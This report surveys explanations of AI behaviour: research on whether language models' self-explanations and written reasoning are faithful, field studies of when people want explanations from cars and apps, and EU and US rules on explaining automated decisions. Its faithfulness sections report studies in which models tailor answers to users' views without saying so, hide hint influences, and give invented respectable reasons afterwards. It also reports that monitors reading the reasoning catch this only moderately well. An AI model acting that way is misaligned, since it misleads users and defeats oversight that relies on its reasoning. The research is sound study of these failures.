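An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers without being faithful to how the model produces them. Someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the 1 will predict its sums correctly, although Anthropic's tracing found that the model uses a different method. Prediction may be enough for a user who wants to know how a system will treat the next case, but an engineer looking for the cause of a fault needs a faithful explanation.

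### Training models to name the right word

If explanations are unreliable by default, training might improve them, but nobody has true explanations to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate ones from the model's own behaviour. For each text, they hid one word at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. They treated the word that caused the largest fall when hidden as the correct explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate".

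They trained two fairly old models, Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain themselves in one of three ways: by listing the most important word, by blanking it out, or by changing a word so that the answer would flip. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit really did flip the answer. These are the pass rates of the larger model on the sentiment of short texts:

| | Before training | After training |
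| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the word | 14% | 26% |
| Blanks out the word | 11% | 20% |
| Changes a word | 30% | 60% |

Training raised the pass rate in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, did not have this effect. Doi and colleagues also found that the improvement carried over between styles: a model trained to list words became better at rewriting sentences. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a format.

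The trained model's pass rate of 26 per cent was fairly close to the best that a one-word explanation could do. Even the words that Doi and colleagues had picked by trying every option flipped the larger model's answer in only about 30 per cent of a sample of these texts, and often no single word was decisive. The low pass rate therefore reflects the limits of one-word explanations as much as those of the model. It is not yet known whether the same training would work for the paragraphs of reasons that people usually read.

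### Do the tests suit language models?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. Most tests edit the input and compare the answers, a method developed for simpler models. It assumes that the same input gives the same answer, that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, and that each part of the input contributes separately.

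Language models break all three assumptions. They can answer the same question differently on different runs. Removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also ignore the input text and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still label a review as positive or negative after someone has deleted every word that expresses a feeling.

Randomness is the easiest of these problems to handle. Siegel and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely token, which removes most of the variation. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most common answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent, and the actual gain was 36 per cent. Chance therefore accounts for 22 of the 64 percentage points between the actual gain and a perfect score.

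The model's sensitivity to small edits is a more serious objection. Perhaps "greyish" changed the answer only because any extra word might have done so, and no sensible explanation would mention that. In that case the model did not conceal a reason, because there was none. Still, its explanation attributed the answer to the sweeping, and a reader who believed this would be wrong about what made the difference. The test is therefore stronger evidence about how far to rely on the explanation than about what happened inside the model.

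The point about ignoring the input partly supports the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, but the answer stays the same without them, that can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. They also leave aside tests in which an observer predicts the model's answers, so they argue mainly against editing the input.

They also argue that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. However, models' own explanations have a small advantage over those from other models, which is some evidence against this argument.

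They propose judging explanations by whether they help people act well. For example, a medical system could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The advantage is that the doctor can check the evidence regardless of what the model did internally. But people often find a model's reasons persuasive even when its answer is wrong, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Some test of faithfulness is therefore still necessary.

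### What written reasoning leaves out

Current reasoning models write a long working text before they answer. Much of the research on whether this text is faithful uses hints like the professor's opinion about 91. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test. The researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of these cases in which the working text acknowledges the hint's influence. Using open-ended questions makes it unlikely that the model gives the hinted answer by chance.

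A model's score on a hint test depends on what counts as acknowledging the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) counts "The professor's suggestion points to B" but treats "the answer is supposed to be C" as ambiguous because it names no source. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues point out that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because fewer models are misled by the hint, which leaves fewer cases to score.

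Newer work uses influences that still affect better models, such as the user's own opinions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. A typical question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received information that revealed the user's political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of her emails. This information was either a plain summary of her views or raw material from which the model had to infer them.

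Gema and colleagues measured how often a model's answer matched the user's preference but its reasoning didn't include a decision to tailor the answer. If 50 of 100 answers match and the reasoning includes the decision in 30 of those 50, this rate is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.2$. For all 15 models, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Among answers that matched the preference, every model's reasoning also included the decision less often when the model had to infer the user's views.

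This is a stricter standard than mentioning the hint, because reasoning that refers to the user's views and then simply argues for them does not pass. The measure also has some noise, since each question has only two sides and an answer can match by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the information. When they checked the scoring with a second model, the main findings held but the absolute rates often differed, so the pattern across conditions is more reliable than any single figure.

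The pattern matters most for agents, which get much of their information from emails, files and websites. Another model that checked the transcripts for tailored answers did only moderately well, and would have ranked a tailored and an untailored case correctly a little over 70 per cent of the time. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by 1 or 2 points when the information was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

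Asking a model afterwards is no more dependable. In the experiment with the lists, Hao and colleagues then asked why the expected item was missing. They knew the true cause because they had planted it, in sentences that gave either a plausible reason or an extreme one, such as hatred of humans.

| | Left out the item after a plausible sentence | Gave the plausible sentence as the reason | Gave the extreme sentence as the reason |
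| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 14% | 1% |

When the models did not give the planted reason, they often gave a respectable one instead, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. The figures for plausible sentences may be too low, because Hao and colleagues report a follow-up for every list with a planted sentence, which would include lists that still contained the item. If DeepSeek-R1 never gave the planted reason for those lists, its rate among the lists that lacked the item would be about 63 per cent instead of 35. The same correction barely changes the results for extreme sentences. Training that discourages hateful text could explain some of the gap between the two kinds of sentence, but it would also make explanations least faithful where the true reason is most objectionable.

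### Reasoning and its summary

Hao and colleagues left out closed models because the public cannot see their reasoning. Users of such models often see a summary instead. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), this summary is a small fraction of the hidden reasoning, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes it.

A summary can leave out the real cause of an answer even when the reasoning states it. Suppose the reasoning about 91 had included the remark that the professor was probably right. A summary might reduce this to "checked 91 for small divisors and concluded that it is prime". The reasoning would pass a test of faithfulness, but the summary, which is the only text the user sees, would fail it. A summary also cannot restore an influence that the reasoning never recorded. Tests on raw reasoning therefore give at best a rough idea of how far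 a user can rely on the summary, and someone would have to test the summaries themselves.

However, Mayne and colleagues found that observers predicted the behaviour of Qwen 3 models better from the explanations in the models' answers than from their raw reasoning, even though the reasoning was over five times as long (722 words on average against 135). One likely reason is that the researchers had asked the models to explain their decisions, whereas the reasoning served as working notes. The explanations were not summaries of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that summaries are equally informative. It does suggest that a system should keep the full reasoning for auditors and write a separate explanation for users.

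### Citations

A citation is also a kind of justification, and a system can likewise choose it before or after reaching an answer. The system may base its answer on a document it has found, or it may answer from what it learned in training and then look for a document that agrees. The reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases. Checking that the document supports the answer shows that the citation is a good justification, but not that the system used the document to produce the answer.

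Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she has 14 days to return a laptop and cites the shop's returns policy, which does give 14 days. To find out whether the assistant used the policy or only cited it, a tester can change the figure to 21 in a copy and ask again. If the answer becomes 21 days, it came from the policy. If the assistant still answers 14 and cites the edited policy, it did not base its answer on the policy, and customers will get the wrong answer as soon as the shop extends its deadline.

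Changing the figure is a better test than deleting the policy. Without the policy, the assistant might find the same 14 days on another page or remember it from training, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the policy had played no part. The word-insertion test has the same weakness when a text contains two sufficient reasons.

Instructing a model to credit its sources may not be enough. Gema and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to attribute all relevant information to its source and state how each source had shaped the answer. On seven of the 15 models, the prompt narrowed the difference between how well they recorded the influence of tool results and of user messages, but on four it widened the difference. On four of the seven, the difference shrank mainly because the models became worse at recording the influence of the user's message. The experiment tested a user's preferences,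 not factual claims with links, so the instruction may work better for citations. Developers who add it should still edit some sources and check that the answers change accordingly.

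## Field studies and surveys of when people want explanations

In most of the experiments with people, researchers decided when an explanation would appear. Researchers also use field studies and surveys to try to find out when people want one. The answers depend heavily on the method, because asking for an explanation during a ride takes more effort than saying yes to one in a survey.

### Requests on real roads

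In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in real cars. Using mixed reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view, they showed passengers what the car had detected, where its attention was focused, or both. The graphics appeared constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and their own awareness of the situation without adding to their mental effort, even though it gave no reasons for the car's behaviour. Kim and colleagues also concluded that estimated traffic risk could control when explanations appear, particularly when passengers are overwhelmed with information.

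The advantage in this work applied mainly to overloaded passengers, so *Explainability in Automated Driving* goes too far when it cites the work for the claim that people prefer explanations only in critical conditions. A system that explains only when it detects risk would also tend not to explain the stop at the green light, which is puzzling but not dangerous.

A year later, largely the same team recorded what passengers asked for. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) drove 29 people along a 14.8-kilometre route of city streets and faster roads in South Korea. A human driver sat behind a mirrored partition, and the passengers believed the car was driving itself. They could read, eat or use their phones. Whenever they wanted to know more about what the car was doing, they said "now" and then described the explanation they wanted.

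Passengers made an average of 4.5 requests in about half an hour. Two made none, and four made more than ten each, with a maximum of 19. These four must have made at least 52 of the roughly 130 requests, or 40 per cent, so the totals largely reflect a few curious or nervous people. Longer rides did not lead to more requests.

About 30 per cent of the requests concerned stopping, 23 per cent slowing down, 17 per cent turning and 14 per cent changing lanes. In half of the requests, passengers asked only what the car was doing, and in the rest they also asked why, most often because of traffic lights or traffic. Some passengers wanted to hear about a turn while the car was still waiting at the lights.

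Passengers made the most requests per hour while relaxing or looking out of the window, and fewer while reading or using a phone. This could mean that busy passengers don't want explanations, or that they don't notice anything to ask about. *Explainability in Automated Driving* argues that an explanation matters most to someone who hasn't seen a hazard, such as a pedestrian about to cross, and is redundant for someone who has. If so, passengers who miss a hazard may benefit most from an explanation but be the least likely to ask for one.

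### Predicting the requests

Kim and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the ten seconds around each request, using data on the car's motion, speed and controls, and wristband readings of skin conductance and heartbeat. These windows made up less than 5 per cent of the data, so a model that never predicted a request would have been right over 95 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on moments with and without a request. Such a model would score only 50 per cent on this measure, and their best model scored 86.4 per cent.

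Based on the other printed figures, about 46 out of 1,000 moments would be close to a request. The model would flag 34 of these, miss 12 and wrongly flag 11 others. Without the wristband, the model's balanced accuracy fell only to 84.3 per cent, so a car could make similar predictions from sensors it already has.

These results probably overstate how well the model would work for a new passenger. Kim and colleagues kept the data from each request entirely in either the training set or the test set, but they do not say they did the same for each passenger. The model may therefore have been trained on other requests from the people it was tested on, and everyone travelled the same route. The researchers also report signs of overfitting, where a model learns details of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. The window also includes the five seconds after the passenger said "now", when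 she was talking to an experimenter. Talking can affect skin conductance and heartbeat, so the model may partly have detected the request rather than the need for an explanation.

The model's ten-second window is also too coarse to test the timing rules from the formal work. The model can indicate that a passenger is likely to want an explanation around now, but not whether the car should speak three seconds before it stops or one second after.

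### Ratings of driving videos

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people, mostly students, to watch 38 short driving videos and imagine being passengers. After each video, the participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. Average ratings for the videos ranged from 2.3 to 8.2.

Near-crashes had the strongest correlation with perceived need for an explanation (0.18), followed by merging or changing lanes (0.12) and slowing down (0.11). The presence of pedestrians (0.02) and stop signs (0.01) had almost no correlation with it. All these correlations are weak, and even the one for near-crashes accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. People also disagreed a lot about the same video, with an average standard deviation of 3 points. They agreed most about a sudden brake and least about a car that gradually sped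 up. Shen and colleagues suggest that need depends on how far events depart from what the passenger expects, which would explain why stop signs matter so little.

This differs from the requests on the road, where stopping was the most common subject and many people asked about stops at red lights, but the two results measure different things. Stops are frequent in city traffic, so they can produce many requests even if few of them need explaining. The real drives also included no safety-critical events, so passengers had no near-crashes to ask about. A passenger who looks up from her phone when the car stops may also not know that the light is red, while someone watching a video has probably seen it.

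Shen and colleagues had five other students mark when an explanation should come in each of 1,103 video clips. A model trained on these marks picked out such moments only a little better than chance, scoring 0.63 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for random guessing. It did best when it had to find only the highest-rated moments.

The marks are also weak evidence about timing. The researchers assumed that every clip contained at least one moment worth explaining. They also accepted only moments before the car acted, so the dataset cannot show that people prefer explanations before an action. They justified this restriction with the inconclusive preliminary study by Haspiel and colleagues.

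### Everyday software

Most people use word processors and phone apps far more often than self-driving cars, and they want different things explained about them. *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026) notes that explanations of AI usually justify an output, while those in everyday software often help people use it. In *Identifying Explanation Needs*, Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025) asked 66 people what they had needed explained in three programs they had recently used, and what they had done when they got stuck. The last column shows how often respondents described behaviour that the software could have detected.

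| Subject of the need | Needs reported | With detectable behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to do something | 99 | 83% |
| Why the system did something | 35 | about 90% |
| Unfamiliar terms or subject matter | 15 | 27% |
| Privacy and security | 11 | 9% |
| The user interface | 3 | 67% |

The most common behaviours were moving back and forth between screens and cancelling an action. Deters and colleagues propose using such behaviours to trigger explanations. These triggers would miss most privacy questions, since someone who wonders what an app does with her location may keep using it normally.

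It is also unclear how many false alarms these triggers would cause, because the survey covered only occasions when people had needed an explanation. Suppose that people need help with a task in 20 of 1,000 sessions, and that they move back and forth in a third of those and in 5 per cent of the rest. (Only the third is based on the survey, and it is approximate.) The trigger would then fire about 7 times for people who need help and 49 times for people who don't. With that many false alarms, a small help icon could be acceptable, but a message that interrupts people probably would not be.

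### When to explain automatically

The answers about everyday software also show that the best moment for an explanation depends on the task. People wanted a mistake in a spreadsheet formula explained while they were still typing. They did not need an explanation after one wrong password, which was probably a typo, but they did after several. They also wanted to know what was happening during long loading times, what had gone wrong after an error, and whether an action posed a security risk. Security risks are the clearest case for an automatic explanation, because people may not notice them.

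*XAIR* (Xu, Todi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 506 people about an imagined pair of glasses that recommended things such as music while they brushed their teeth or recipes while they made dinner. About 90 per cent wanted explanations, but only 14 per cent wanted them all the time. Most (63 per cent) wanted them only when the need arose. In interviews with 20 of the participants, this mainly meant when a recommendation was new or strange.

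Partly on this basis, Xu and colleagues recommend that explanations always be available but normally appear only on request. The system should show one automatically in some cases, such as when a recommendation is unfamiliar or surprising. For example, a reminder to take an umbrella on a sunny morning should come with the forecast of rain. Twelve experts helped to develop these guidelines. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviews 58 studies of users and describes a similar combination, in which the system gives an explanation automatically and people can ask for more.

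The survey's finding that 90 per cent of people want explanations is compatible with the small number of requests on the road. Of the 29 passengers, 27 asked for at least one explanation, but most of the time they didn't ask for any. A designer who knew only the survey figure might build a car that gives far too many explanations.

### What the questions and the volunteers do to the answers

Deters and colleagues describe two ways surveys mislead. People offered a specific explanation tend to accept it because accepting seems to have no downside, an attitude earlier researchers called the "why-not mentality". If researchers ask an open question, people have to guess what they might have wanted, which may differ from what they would want in practice. The survey about the glasses could have both problems because it offered explanations for recommendations that nobody had received.

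Asking people about recent experiences reduces guesswork but relies on memory. People reported a negative emotion, most often annoyance, in over 60 per cent of the cases they described to Deters and colleagues. Needing an explanation may often be annoying, but people may also remember annoying episodes better than mild confusion.

Even the requests passengers made on the road were not entirely natural. Kim and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated demand for explanations, because passengers knew the study's purpose, had seen example explanations and may have wanted to please the experimenters, two of whom sat in the car. Passengers had to say a few words to ask for an explanation, but they did not have to put up with a car that explained too much.

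Logs of what people open unprompted would be better evidence, but few logs from ordinary use have been published. Deters and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer. Its software offered explanations at every point, and the researchers tracked which ones participants opened. Participants had to spend time on each explanation, which counteracts the why-not mentality, but this method requires someone to write an explanation for every part of the program in advance. The fact-checking experiment, in which most people opened the AI's source documents, is a poor substitute because its task encouraged them to open the documents.

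App reviews are spontaneous, and researchers can collect thousands of them. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) defines an explanation need as a knowledge gap that someone expresses in feedback. This definition excludes people who are confused but write nothing, including those who delete the app. Reviews can therefore show what kinds of explanation people lack, but not how common each need is.

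Relying on volunteers can make demand for explanations look too low or too high. People who are afraid of self-driving cars may want explanations most but are unlikely to volunteer for a ride in one, while technology enthusiasts may volunteer readily and ask more questions than most passengers would.

### Familiarity and fixed timing rules

People probably need fewer explanations as they get to know a system. *Explainability in Automated Driving* argues that drivers who see the same behaviour repeatedly come to understand it and stop needing explanations, but need them again in new or dangerous situations. A system that ignores this will explain too much in familiar situations and too little in new ones. The argument is plausible, but it is based on theories of driving and learning, not on measurements of how demand for explanations changes over time.

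The surveys only partly support the idea that people want fewer explanations as they gain experience. In the survey by Deters and colleagues, eleven answers linked the need for an explanation to using a function for the first time, or for the first time after an update. Some people who worked on AI told Xu and colleagues that they didn't want explanations because they knew the algorithms well enough. But people who had never heard of AI were also less likely to want explanations, apparently because they didn't know what to use them for. So demand might rise at first, as people learn what they can ask, and fall later.

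*From App Features to Explanation Needs* (2025) cites a finding that knowing an app may affect how people want explanations presented, but not whether they need them. In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to test 58 people's knowledge of browsers and office software. The scores were unrelated to how much detail people wanted. However, the researchers recruited personal contacts, nearly half of them students, and did not measure whether anyone's need for explanations changed with practice.

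Kim and colleagues studied only people who had never ridden in a highly automated car, and each person rode once. The researchers think demand for explanations may fall once passengers see the car as reliable, since people rarely ask a human driver to explain ordinary driving. To test this, a study would need to follow the same passengers over weeks of normal use.

If demand does fall, explaining every stop three seconds beforehand will become less useful with every ride, even if three seconds is the right timing. In an invented example, listening to an explanation takes a passenger 0.3 units of effort and saves her 0.6 if she needs it. The car should then explain a stop only if she is more than 50 per cent likely to need the explanation. If this chance is 90 per cent the first time and falls by a fifth with each explanation, it will be 72 per cent the second time, 58 per cent the third and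 46 per cent the fourth, so the car should explain the first three stops and then stay silent unless she asks. If it explained every one of 50 stops, 47 of the explanations would take more effort than they save on average.

The car would have to keep a separate count for each kind of event. A commuter may understand stops at red lights after one ride, but she may encounter an ambulance at a green light only twice a year and forget the explanation in between. A software update that changes how the car gives way should also reset the relevant count, because an experienced passenger's expectations would be out of date.

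## Laws and standards on when an explanation is due

Designers of cars and apps can mostly decide for themselves when an explanation is worth giving, but lenders, employers and public authorities often can't, because the law gives people a right to reasons for some decisions about them. A refused loan shows how these rules differ. In the invented example used earlier for provenance records, a bank's software gives an applicant 41 points out of 100, partly because her credit report lists a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Suppose the bank requires 50 points and she would have scored 58 without the debt.

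### Before the decision

In the EU, the first duty comes from Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They require an organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions about them, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. If the bank gets the data from the applicant, it must tell her this when it collects the data. If it gets the data from someone else, such as a credit bureau, it generally has up to a month.

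At this stage the bank can only describe its general method. It might tell her that it calculates a score from income, existing debts and payment history, and that it refuses applicants who score below 50. It can't mention the debt, because it hasn't looked at her credit report yet.

These duties cover decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. The bank could argue that they don't apply because a loan officer reviewed this applicant's case, but that argument is weak if the officer merely confirmed what the score indicated. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that even a score from a separate company counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

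The EU's AI Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This duty does not start until December 2027. In a manual, Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) interprets the duty broadly and advises deployers to mention the right to an explanation twice, once when they collect the data or use the system and again in the decision notice.

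### After the decision, on request

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask, after an automated decision, for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The organisation normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. Lawyers long disagreed about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it includes an explanation of the individual result.

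A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining this. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain how it had reached the real one. The law therefore requires the explanation to be faithful to how the decision was made. A bank would not meet this requirement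 by having a language model write a sensible reason that played no part in the score.

More detail doesn't necessarily help a company comply. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores covering a year. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

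For the loan, such a counterfactual explanation might be "We would have approved your application if your credit report had not listed an unpaid debt of €600." She would know that the debt wasn't hers. But several counterfactuals may be true of the same decision. If she would also have been approved with a different postcode, the bank could mention the debt and leave out the postcode. The judgment does not settle how a company should choose between true counterfactuals.

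Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to trade secrets. CK can check her own data, but an authority may have to check whether the explanation matches a secret method.

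The one-month deadline did not get CK a prompt explanation. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed her one, and more than five years later she was still trying to have that decision enforced.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person had the final say. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, deployers must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. People have a right to this explanation if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness.

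The Act sets no deadline for the answer, but the Sozialministerium suggests using the GDPR's one-month deadline. It also recommends that the deployer state whether the AI's contribution was low, medium or high, how much each criterion counted, and whether a person could have corrected the result. For the loan, these details would show the applicant what the officer did, which a GDPR answer about the score might leave out.

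It is doubtful whether she can use Article 86 today. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the original start date of 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the rules for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since August.

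Two other provisions leave little of this right for now. Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly from then on. The exemption covers the whole regulation apart from its bans on certain practices, so it appears to include Article 86. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

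The amendment's introductory text widens the exemption further by extending it to later units of the same type and model if at least one unit was sold before the date. A bank that buys an unchanged scoring product in 2029 could therefore be exempt if the product first went on sale in 2027. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls the effect on older systems a structural gap in the law.

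This reading follows from the wording, but a court could disagree, for example because Article 86 protects individuals and the legislators did not change its date. A borrower refused a loan in December 2026 would still be unwise to rely on a court disagreeing.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR's right replaces Article 86's wherever both would apply. The Austrian ministry considers the question open and advises companies to answer under both laws when in doubt.

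### Reasons without a request

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days, without waiting to be asked, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, explains that an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers.

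Under a Federal Reserve Board (2011) rule on these notices, the lender can either give its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must answer within 30 days. If both use all the time available, the lender could notify her on day 30, receive her request on day 90 and give its reasons on day 120.

The lender must give its main reasons, and they must be specific. Under the rule, as quoted in a post on BankersOnline, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or that her score was too low, so "You scored 41 and needed 50" would be insufficient even if true. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

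CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces sample forms that lenders can use. Four notify people of a refusal or similar decision, and a fifth tells them of their right to ask for reasons. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice when negative information led to the refusal. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the applicant then has 60 days to obtain more details about that information. She needs those details to trace the wrong debt.

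If she applies on day 0 with a complete application and the bank refuses her on day 9, this is what she can expect:

| | In the EU | In the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | A privacy notice with the general logic of automated decisions | No equivalent notice under the credit rules described here |
| Day 9 | The refusal, for which the GDPR requires no individual reasons | The refusal, which may already include "delinquent credit obligations" as a reason |
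| By day 30 | Nothing further unless she asks | The main reasons, or notice of her right to them |
| If she asks | An answer within a month, or up to three if the request is complex | An answer within 30 days, if the first notice gave no reasons |
| Likely content | Which data counted, how the bank used them, and perhaps what would have changed the result | A short list of factors |

For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to tell refused applicants without delay and to mention any automated assessment. Lenders must also give a clear explanation of that assessment if the applicant asks for one.

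The American rule suits people who would not think to ask for an explanation or who don't suspect an error. The European right offers more to people who do ask, if they get an answer. The Sozialministerium cites studies in which organisations often ignored requests for information or answered them inadequately. BEUC wants EU guidelines to encourage companies to explain decisions without being asked, and to require a company that believes it owes no explanation to say why within a short, fixed time. It would be sensible to combine the two approaches by sending the main reasons with every refusal and giving a longer explanation to people who ask.

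### What the standards add

None of these rights would help the passenger whose car stops at a green light, because the stop has no legal or similarly significant effect on her. Technical standards cover such cases, though manufacturers can usually choose whether to follow them.

IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users, the public and accident investigators. Level 0 means no transparency. The levels for users are roughly as follows:

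| Level | What the user gets | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A manual with principles of operation and example scenarios | Before use |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Before use |
| 3 | A brief explanation of the latest action, on request | After the action |
| 4 | An answer about what the system would do in a given situation, on request | Before any action |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs and situation | Throughout |

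An inspector can check most of this by trying the system, which is harder with a phrase like "clear and meaningful". But the levels mainly describe which kinds of explanation are available. A car with a button for asking "Why did you just do that?" has the function for level 3, but someone would still have to test whether its answers are true. A higher level isn't always better, because continuous explanation can create more work for people than it saves. The scale also doesn't separately cover a single unprompted message a few seconds before the car stops.

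ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is about methods. It describes ways to make AI systems explainable and relates them to what different people need at each stage of a system's life. It can help a bank choose between a counterfactual and a list of weights, but it is guidance and sets no pass mark for the letter that the applicant receives. (IEEE also has a separate guide to the architecture of explainable AI.)

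In 2020 the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on explaining AI-assisted decisions. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) is a workbook that summarises it. The guidance recommends that organisations tell people about an AI-assisted decision before making it, then give a truthful explanation "at the right time". It lists six kinds of explanation: the reasons, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact. Each kind has one part about how the organisation built and runs the system, which it can prepare in advance, and another about the particular result.

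The full guidance recommends layering, which means giving people the most important kinds of explanation first and making the others available if they want them. The refused applicant might first read about the debt and whom to contact, then open a second page about how the bank tests its model for bias. As with the shopping robot's layered answers, many people will never read past the first page, and the bank decides what to leave for the second. The guidance is not a statutory code, and it doesn't set a specific time for what it calls "the right time".

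### Making the duty measurable

Leue and colleagues cite an analysis which concluded that the AI Act's rules are too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. That criticism is fair for Article 86, which sets no deadline and doesn't define "meaningful". It applies less to the American rule, since anyone can check whether a letter arrived within 30 days and gave a reason other than a low score. The Court of Justice also ruled out some answers, such as a bare formula.

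Some of the vagueness is also deliberate, because Article 86 covers hiring, credit and border control, and a test designed for loan letters would not suit all of them. Legislators usually leave such details to technical standards, but the standards are late, and their delay is one reason stated in the July amendment for postponing the high-risk rules.

A measurable duty for refused loans could combine four tests:

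1. **Time.** Every refused applicant receives the main reasons within a fixed number of days.
2. **Accuracy.** An auditor changes the stated factor in a copy of the application and runs the same version of the model again. If the letter states that the bank would have approved her without the debt, the score must reach 50.
3. **Omissions.** The auditor also changes factors that the letter leaves out, such as the postcode. If one of them matters more than the stated reason, the letter fails.
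4. **Use.** People who read the letter can tell whether they have something to contest.

The second and third tests require the bank to keep the model version and the data it used, and a provenance record would do this. The fourth comes closest to what the Court of Justice called the main purpose of the right, to let people contest a decision. Suppose 200 volunteers each read a refusal letter and a file about the applicant, and half the files show that the bank relied on a wrong fact. If 70 of the 100 readers whose file shows an error contest the decision, and 10 of the other 100 do, the difference is 60 percentage points. A vaguer letter might lead 40 people in each group to contest. It would produce just as many complaints but would not help anyone find the error.

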